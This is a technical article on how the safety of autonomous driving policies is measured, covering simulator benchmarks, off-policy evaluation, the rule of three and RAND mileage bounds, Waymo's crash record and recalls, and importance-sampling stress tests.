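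SafeDrive had the best safety subscores but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they say the version of the driving score used in this comparison reports slow driving separately. They also acknowledge that training data may have differed between the two benchmarks, and that driving scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model.

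Open-loop results are more useful for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different designs. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained a single design at different sizes, and closed-loop failures fell steadily as training compute increased, much as open-loop error did. *DriveMind* (2026) changed the design by adding a way to track uncertain beliefs about the scene, which helped slightly on NAVSIM and much more on Bench2Drive. A developer who had tested only on NAVSIM might have dropped the change. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) sensibly recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

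### Camera-based offline reinforcement learning in rebuilt scenes

Simulators such as NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM render new camera images at every step from a model of a recorded scene, so a camera-based policy can drive in closed loop through what looks like a real street. Noguchi and Yamamoto used NeuroNCAP, which rebuilds scenes from the public nuScenes collection, both to generate their training drives and to test the policies. Their results make it possible to separate some of the effects of training.

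| Training of the same type of network | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, safety-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drives | 73.0% | 65.9% |
| Imitation of expert-like paths in simulated drives | 66.4% | 38.2% |
| The same imitation combined with offline reinforcement learning | 51.1% | 29.9% |

Most of the improvement in safety-critical scenes (28 of 36 points) came without reinforcement learning, but adding it brought most of the improvement in ordinary traffic (15 of 22 points). Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the renderer, since the policy in the first row was trained only on real images. LTF's small loss on rendered images suggests this effect need not be large, but Cao and colleagues used a different renderer.

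Even the policy in the last row crashed in about half of its drives in ordinary traffic. Since Noguchi and Yamamoto tested only in the simulator, their results can't show how much of this crash rate is due to the policy and how much to the simulation.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) made such a comparison by running one driving system three times each on a real route, in a conventional simulator and in a simulator with images rebuilt from recordings. The system failed every run in the conventional simulator but completed every run with the rebuilt images, where its path was also closer to the one it took on the road. A developer relying on the conventional simulator would have rejected a system that could drive the route. The result covers only one scenario, and the paper calls it preliminary.

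### From the simulator to the road

Better images solve only part of the problem. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which describes how to move a policy from CARLA to a real car, distinguishes an observation gap from a dynamics gap. The observation gap arises because the policy learned from complete and exact information about its surroundings. The dynamics gap arises because a real car's tyres, wheelbase and control delay make it respond differently to the same steering command. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found similar gaps with a small-scale vehicle on simple tracks. It recommends starting in simulation, then using real vehicle hardware to refine control and mixed reality to check perception.

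A common measure of a simulator's value is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines as the correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and in reality. A value near 1 means that improvements in the simulator tend to carry over to reality, but the simulated rates can still be wrong. If three policies crash in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated drives and in 2%, 4% and 6% of real ones, the correlation is perfect even though the simulated crash rates are half the real ones.

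*Sim2Val* (2025) uses simulation to sharpen road measurements instead of replacing them. Its researchers took events from road tests of a learned policy, such as driving through an intersection, and turned each into a simulation with two seconds of recording followed by eight seconds of closed-loop driving. They could then correct the road average for an unusually easy or hard sample of events:

corrected average = road average − β × (simulated average for the road events − simulated average for a much larger set)

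Here β is a factor fitted to the data. If the correlation between paired results is ρ and the larger set is very large, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value. A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the variance about as much as doubling the number of road events. The measures in the road tests included how well the car kept to its lane and how close it came to other road users. Both are available for every event, but the road sample may contain no crashes, in which case a correlation for crashes can't be calculated.

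### Estimating cost from another driver's recordings

A developer with neither a simulator nor permission to test on the road can try off-policy evaluation, which estimates what a new policy's cost would be from drives by somebody else. The basic method, importance weighting, counts a recorded drive more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the formula for reward, and for safety cost it becomes:

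Ĉ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢCᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_β(aₜ | sₜ)

Cᵢ is the cost of recorded drive i, and n is the number of drives. The weight wᵢ is the product, over every step t of that drive, of the probability that the new policy π would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the recorded driver π_β would take it. The estimate is correct on average, but it may vary enormously from one set of recordings to the next.

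Suppose a car decides ten times a second whether to brake or coast. The recorded driver brakes at random half the time, and the new policy brakes 60% of the time. Each braking step in the recording multiplies the weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each coasting step multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

| Length of drive | Weight if the driver braked exactly half the time | Recorded drives roughly equivalent to one test drive |
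|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (1 second) | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 50 steps (5 seconds) | 0.36 | 7 |
| 200 steps (20 seconds) | 0.017 | 2,550 |
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 0.000000001 | 10¹⁷ |

The last column is the average squared weight, which is 1.04 to the power of the number of steps. The average weight is always 1, so if most drives have tiny weights, a few must have huge ones. After 200 steps, a drive with 120 braking steps has a weight of 56, over 3,000 times that of a drive with 100. A few unusual drives then determine the whole estimate. The two drivers in this example are fairly similar, and the calculation assumes that the developer knows the recorded driver's probabilities. For human drivers, the developer has to estimate those as well.

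*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes that basic importance weighting works only for policies very close to the recorded driver. Other methods avoid multiplying ratios over a whole drive. Some compare how often the new policy and the recorded driver reach each situation and take each action there, and others learn a model of the environment and simulate the new policy in it. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) notes that errors in such models build up over long drives, and reduces them by generating short pieces of a drive and joining them.

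None of these methods can supply information about actions that nobody recorded. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states that importance weighting requires every combination of situation and action the new policy can reach to have some chance of appearing in the data. Suppose the new policy swerves onto the hard shoulder to avoid a stopped lorry, and no recorded driver did. The shoulder might be clear or end in a ditch. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can show which is true, however many drives they contain.

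In *AD4RL*, Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024) trained offline policies on recordings of real drivers on a US highway. They judged off-policy evaluation too unreliable to test the policies and instead ran all their tests in a simulator.

### Choosing a policy without driving it

Developers who train policies offline usually try different settings, which produces many candidate policies, and they must then choose one. Liu and colleagues chose settings for DSRL's methods by running policies in the simulator. They tuned the safety settings under a cost limit of 40 and kept the combination that performed best overall. They wanted to measure the best each method could achieve, and they explicitly leave the question of how to choose without test driving to other research. A developer who has only recordings may choose a worse policy from the same candidates.

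Choosing by estimated cost also makes the chosen policy look safer than it is. If 20 candidates all have a true average cost of 15, and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest estimate will be about 9.4 on average. Under a cost limit of 10, the developer would typically pick a policy that seems to comply but has a true average cost 50% above the limit.

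Selecting policies in a simulator has a milder form of the same problem. Noguchi and Yamamoto compared reward settings and mixtures of training data on the same two sets of scenes they used for their main results, so the best combination's lead may be partly due to chance. A simulator that ranks policies correctly is good enough for choosing between them, but the winner's simulated cost is a useful estimate of real danger only if the simulated crash rates are also right.

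## How much failure-free driving is needed to show safety

Even in a perfectly realistic simulator, a test includes only a limited number of drives, so a policy that never crashes in the test may still crash later. The fewer the drives, the higher its true crash rate could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy crashes with probability p in each drive, and the result of one drive has no bearing on the next. The probability that n drives all pass without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

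(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Drives without a crash | Upper bound from the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A bound of 5% means that a policy with a higher crash rate would get through the test without a crash less than one time in twenty. The tested policy's true crash rate may be lower, even zero. A single crash in 60 drives would raise the bound to about 8%.

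The driving tests published in November 2026 usually consist of 60 drives, 20 from each of three training runs. Each run starts from a different random seed and produces a different network, so the 5% bound applies to the average crash rate of the three policies. A developer would install only one of them, and 20 drives without a crash are consistent with a crash rate as high as 14% for that policy. The test also includes only three trials of the training method, so even if all three policies were good, up to 63% of training runs could still produce bad ones (1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63).

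### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for RAND, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to real roads, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

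That distance shows only that the car is no worse than the average human driver. To show that it is better, a developer has to tell two low rates apart:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

Here λ (lambda) is the car's true rate per mile and λ₀ is the human rate. The figure 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the car causes 20% fewer deaths, n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, there would be about 124 deaths with average human drivers and about 99 with the car, a difference just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

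| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show the car is no worse | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries to show safety before release. Only crash rates seemed possible to compare through test driving, and even that might take years.

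The calculation has barely changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives a 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 272 million failure-free miles. The 2024 rate of 1.19 would have required 252 million. For the first half of 2026, FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.02, which raises the requirement to 294 million. As human driving gets safer, a driverless car has to cover more distance to show that it is as safe.

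### When miles are not equal trials

The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same car under the same conditions, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet completes 270 million miles without a death and then receives an update that makes it ten times as deadly as the average human driver. It would still have a 58% chance of driving the next 5 million miles without a death. The combined record would then be 275 million miles without a death, which would look like stronger evidence of safety than the record before the update.

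Miles also differ in difficulty. If q_ω is the share of test miles driven in context ω, such as a city or a type of weather, and λ_ω is the car's failure rate there, the test measures the average:

λ = Σ q_ω λ_ω

A fleet can lower this average by driving more in easy places. A clean record also bounds the failure rate much less tightly in each context than overall. With no failures in n miles, the upper bound for a single context is 3 / (q_ω n). If 1% of 272 million clean miles were in heavy rain, the car's death rate in heavy rain could still be 100 times the human average. If none were in snow, the record gives no upper bound on the death rate in snow. More miles in the same conditions therefore cannot measure or close a generalisation gap.

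The miles are also not independent, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes how Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. A fault in shared software can stop many cars on the same evening, whereas a human driver's mistake at a dark junction has little effect on drivers elsewhere in the city.

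### Waymo's record

Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total for four metropolitan areas at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and the company added about 92 million miles there in the next six months. At that pace, Waymo would take about 18 months to drive the distance that RAND's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than 12 years to cover.

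The total is very close to the 272 million miles calculated above, but it does not meet the RAND standard because the record includes a death. An Arizona Daily Star article, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. With one death, the requirement rises to about 430 million miles, whoever was at fault. The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

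For less severe crashes, the evidence is much stronger.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are calculated from those counts and allow for chance in Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the human benchmark. The top row is based on very few crashes. Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

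Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles per mile instead of crashes per mile. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because human crash rates vary from one district to another.
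4. It raises the rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people do not report to the police.

Without the last step, which corrects for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. If some of those also go unreported, the true human rates are higher and the comparison slightly understates Waymo's advantage.

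The benchmark also explains much of the difference between cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, but its own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmarks differ much more, at 6.71 and 2.49.

The reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and they include cases where another driver ran into the Waymo car.

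The methods come from peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that their study at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% while the mileage grew almost fortyfold, so the early result is unlikely to have been luck.

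### Independent checks and objections

Waymo has an interest in these results, so independent studies are valuable. The most useful one is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

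Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction lies between about 60% and 76% after allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes. Injury crashes fell by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven relatively little there. A developer entering a new city may therefore have to wait a long time before it has enough local data for a reliable comparison.

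A common objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure the company's effect on present-day traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. That is a fair defence of the method, but a car could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one.

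Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter comparison. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these drivers. The reductions against all drivers were 88% and 92%, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. The study did not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

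Street type is a harder problem. Jacobs points out that in the IIHS data, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets are milder, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the cars drive. Waymo's weighting by district only partly corrects for this, because a district contains both fast and slow roads. Waymo cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did. This could be because they do more of their driving at night, but Waymo says it cannot correct for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

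Other companies' safety is harder to judge, because they must report crashes but not mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) is an early study that could compare both Waymo and its former competitor Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers', and Cruise's was significantly higher. Because the two companies' results differed so much in the same city, one company's good record is weak evidence about another's.

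### School buses, roadworks and floods

Crash statistics count only crashes, but recalls and investigations can reveal dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, particularly in situations too rare to affect an average.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopping for such buses and then driving on too early. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update released in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. This change interacted with the older feature, so the software in some cars classified them as blocking the bus and needing to move. The peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles could not have revealed this fault, because the study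 came out three months before the update.

Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. By then it knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour. But the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In an independent commentary, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judged that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

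At least one of the later violations had a different cause. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Such a safety record therefore measures the policy and its human support together.

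Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's chief safety officer has said that the company's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, and this may well be true. Testing the claim would require the number of encounters and violations for both groups. None of the roughly two dozen Austin violations led to a collision, but by the rule of three, that record is still compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per violation.

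NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations came after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

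Waymo's other recalls in 2026 involved situations that are similarly rare:

- **Freeway roadworks.** Cars could enter construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise them or because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended its freeway service. Its published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so these miles would not have affected it anyway.
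- **Flooded roads.** On faster roads, cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. This reduces how often the cars meet floods but does not teach them to handle one.

The roadworks recall resembles the results of Ghosh and colleagues, whose simulated planners did badly in reconstructed work zones. Waymo's cars had driven far more than any research policy but still made mistakes at roadworks.

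In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only the driver's reaction once the child appeared. A careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time, and NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

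### From robotaxis to research policies

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a driverless service can cause far fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets it serves. It provides very little evidence about the offline-trained policies in research papers. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners, keep to mapped areas and can get help from remote assistants. Engineers also correct the software when something goes wrong. The crash rate reflects that whole system, so it does not show how much any particular training method contributes.

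If each simulated drive covers 300 metres, a distance chosen for illustration, 60 drives add up to 11 miles. If none of them ends in a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is one every 3.7 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had one police-reportable crash about every 246,000 miles. Showing a crash rate no higher than that with 95% confidence would take about 740,000 miles without a crash, or four million simulated drives, and the result would still apply only to the roads and traffic that the simulator generates. Developers can use fewer drives if they search for dangerous situations and correct for how rarely those situations occur.

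## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Finding a failure and estimating its frequency are separate tasks, although testers do both by making traffic more dangerous than usual. An engineer needs only a clear example of a fault to fix it, but comparing the car with human drivers requires a crash rate that weights each dangerous situation by how often it occurs on the road.

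### Making other road users cause a crash

In adversarial scenario generation, an optimiser changes the behaviour of other road users until the policy crashes. A typical objective is:

maximise D(x) + λ log p(x)

Here x describes how the other road users move, D(x) measures how dangerous the resulting drive is, p(x) is the probability of those movements in ordinary traffic, and λ (lambda) sets how much plausibility matters. Without the second term, the optimiser could make a lorry turn round and ram the car.

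STRIVE, a method from *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), keeps traffic movements plausible with a model learned from recordings. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that optimising only for danger can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism can make the scenarios too easy. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a diffusion model steers one chosen vehicle in nuPlan while the planner under test reacts at every step, so the crash results from their interaction rather than a script.

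Many methods for generating collision scenarios can only redirect vehicles already in a recorded scene. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) found that, because of this limit, two of them, CAT and SEAL, could produce collisions from only a small share of scenes. Its own method inserts a new vehicle at the moment of impact and works backwards to generate the path that led there.

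Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way for a failure to happen. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the formal problem:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

The states are s₀ to sₜ, the search chooses the disturbances a₀ to aₜ, such as a pedestrian's movements, and E is the set of failures. Suppose that at each step a simulated pedestrian keeps a steady pace with probability 0.9 and changes pace with probability 0.1. A crash that needs three changes of pace in a row has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. A crash that needs one change of pace followed by two steady steps has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. The second crash is more likely, so the search should return it.

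*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended adaptive stress testing to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search. Until recently, researchers tried such methods almost entirely on simple academic systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to commercial self-driving truck software, searching over noise instead of the behaviour of other drivers. They grouped the failures into common types and extracted a typical noise pattern for each. These patterns caused failures again in the same scenarios and in similar ones, which gives engineers repeatable failures to diagnose.

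The probability of the most likely path to a crash can be far lower than the total probability of a crash, because a thousand less likely paths may together add more to the total. The share of adversarial tests that end in a crash also doesn't measure how often a policy would crash on the road, and it can even rank two policies in the wrong order. In an invented example, half of the tests involve hard braking ahead, which happens in one ordinary drive in 1,000, and the other half involve a driver on the wrong side of the road, which happens in one drive in a million. A policy that crashes only in the wrong-side tests could fail more tests than one that crashes only in the braking tests, yet crash less often on the road.

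| Policy | Crashes when a car ahead brakes hard | Crashes when meeting a wrong-way driver | Crash rate in the test | Crashes per million ordinary drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| B | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | 10.6 |

Policy B crashes three times as often in the test but about a tenth as often on the road.

### Importance sampling

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argued for estimating the probability of danger in ordinary traffic instead of trying to prove that a car drives correctly. One reason is that correct driving is hard to define. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it.

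Let I(x) be 1 if traffic behaviour x leads to a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash probability μ (mu) is then:

μ = Σ p(x) I(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same behaviour in a more dangerous version of the traffic. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

The right-hand side is an average over drives in the dangerous traffic, with each crash weighted by p/q. A tester can therefore run n drives in that traffic and calculate:

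μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Off-policy evaluation applies the same weighting to recordings of another driver, but here the tester chooses q. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every crash possible under p.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one ordinary drive in 10,000 and the policy crashes in 1% of them. If it never crashes otherwise, its crash probability is one in a million. The tester makes cut-ins happen in half of all drives, so each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The number of drives needed to bring the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, down to 10% of μ is:

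n = Var(wI) / (0.1μ)²

| | Ordinary traffic | Cut-ins in half of drives |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million drives | 1 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Weighted crashes per million drives | 1 | 1 |
| Drives needed for a 10% standard error | 100 million | 19,900 |
| Crashes expected in those drives | 100 | 100 |

Both tests need about 100 crashes, but the second collects them about 5,000 times faster.

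### How the estimate can come out too low

Now suppose the policy has a second weakness that the tester does not know about. In one drive in 10,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the policy hits the pedestrian in 4% of those drives. The true crash probability is now five in a million. The tester still makes only cut-ins more common and runs 20,000 drives.

A pedestrian will step out in only about two of those drives. In about 96% of such tests, no pedestrian crash will noticeably affect the result, and the estimate will be close to one in a million, with an apparent standard error of about 10%. In most of the others, a single pedestrian crash in a drive without a cut-in will have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 100 in a million. The average over many tests is still the true risk of five in a million, but a tester who runs only one will probably report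 a fifth of that.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that an estimate can miss a whole region of failures and still pass the usual statistical checks. In a version of their example, a random quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a failure occurs if it is above 4 or below −3.6. A tester who knows only about the upper region moves the centre of the curve to 4. Samples below −3.6 then almost never appear, so the estimate settles at 0.003% when the true probability is 0.019%, and it looks more precise as the tester adds samples.

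They instead estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, and perhaps some safe cases, then estimate the probability of that region. The bound is guaranteed only if any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This may not hold in traffic, since a pedestrian who walks faster may be out of the lane before the car arrives.

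### Dense reinforcement learning and the curse of rarity

A tester could choose q by hand, but Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to do it. Their method works as follows:

1. A model fitted to recorded driving gives the natural probability of each vehicle's next manoeuvre, ten times a second.
2. A measure of danger picks out the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would do it.
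3. The network sets the probability that this vehicle makes that manoeuvre. All the others behave naturally.
4. Each crash counts with weight p/q, multiplied over all the steps of the drive.

Because the method does not alter traffic at most moments, most of the factors in that product are exactly 1, and the weights vary less than in the earlier example of a driver who brakes or coasts at random. The training reward is derived directly from the variance of the estimate, so a crash with a large weight incurs a large penalty.

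Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because very few moments in normal traffic affect whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only those moments in the training data and joined them together, which is why they call the method dense. For 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of time steps.

The table shows how many drives the researchers needed to estimate the crash rate with a 30% margin of error at 90% confidence. In ordinary traffic, they would need to observe about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

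| Test | Drives in ordinary traffic | Drives in learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

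In the 400-metre test, the car crashed in 0.32% of drives in the learned traffic, about 20,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic. To check the method, the researchers also ran over 200 million ordinary simulated drives. The crash rate estimated from those drives agreed with the weighted estimate from the learned traffic, which is good evidence that the method works.

The much larger speed-ups on the test tracks deserve more caution. The real car drove among virtual vehicles and received their positions by radio, so its sensors did not have to detect them. The researchers also used simplified traffic models for these tests to keep the number of laps manageable. None of the speed-ups account for the computation needed to train the network.

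Feng and colleagues also found that their network underestimated the crash rate when it learned only from traffic it controlled itself. If it stopped trying a dangerous manoeuvre, it got no further data on the crashes that manoeuvre could cause. The researchers solved this by collecting training data from a separate, fixed traffic controller that tried the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) point out that dangerous events are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that learning from all the data instead of only the critical part multiplies the variance of each training update by at least 1/p, where p is the share of data that is critical. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times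 higher. As a car gets safer, its failures become rarer, which makes it harder both to improve the car and to measure its safety. They suggest making better use of data on rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations from arising.

### A test of Autoware in 2026

In October 2026, members of the same research group proposed a test that independent organisations could run on any automated car. Part I of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, and Part II (2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The test has one component for finding failures and another for estimating how often they occur.

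The failure-finding part tests 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or merging into a roundabout, and a system fails a skill if it collides even once. Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware hit them in 79% of cases, but this figure does not estimate how often that would happen on the road, because the researchers chose more cases from the dangerous end of the range.

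To estimate the crash rate, the researchers ran Autoware for about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban route in traffic that was more dangerous than usual, and used importance sampling to correct for the added danger. They estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, about 10,000 miles in ordinary simulated traffic would have produced the 30 crashes needed for a 30% margin of error. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles, so the method is most useful for testing cars much safer than Autoware.

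The laps also revealed faults that nobody had designed a scenario to find. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around an encroaching vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

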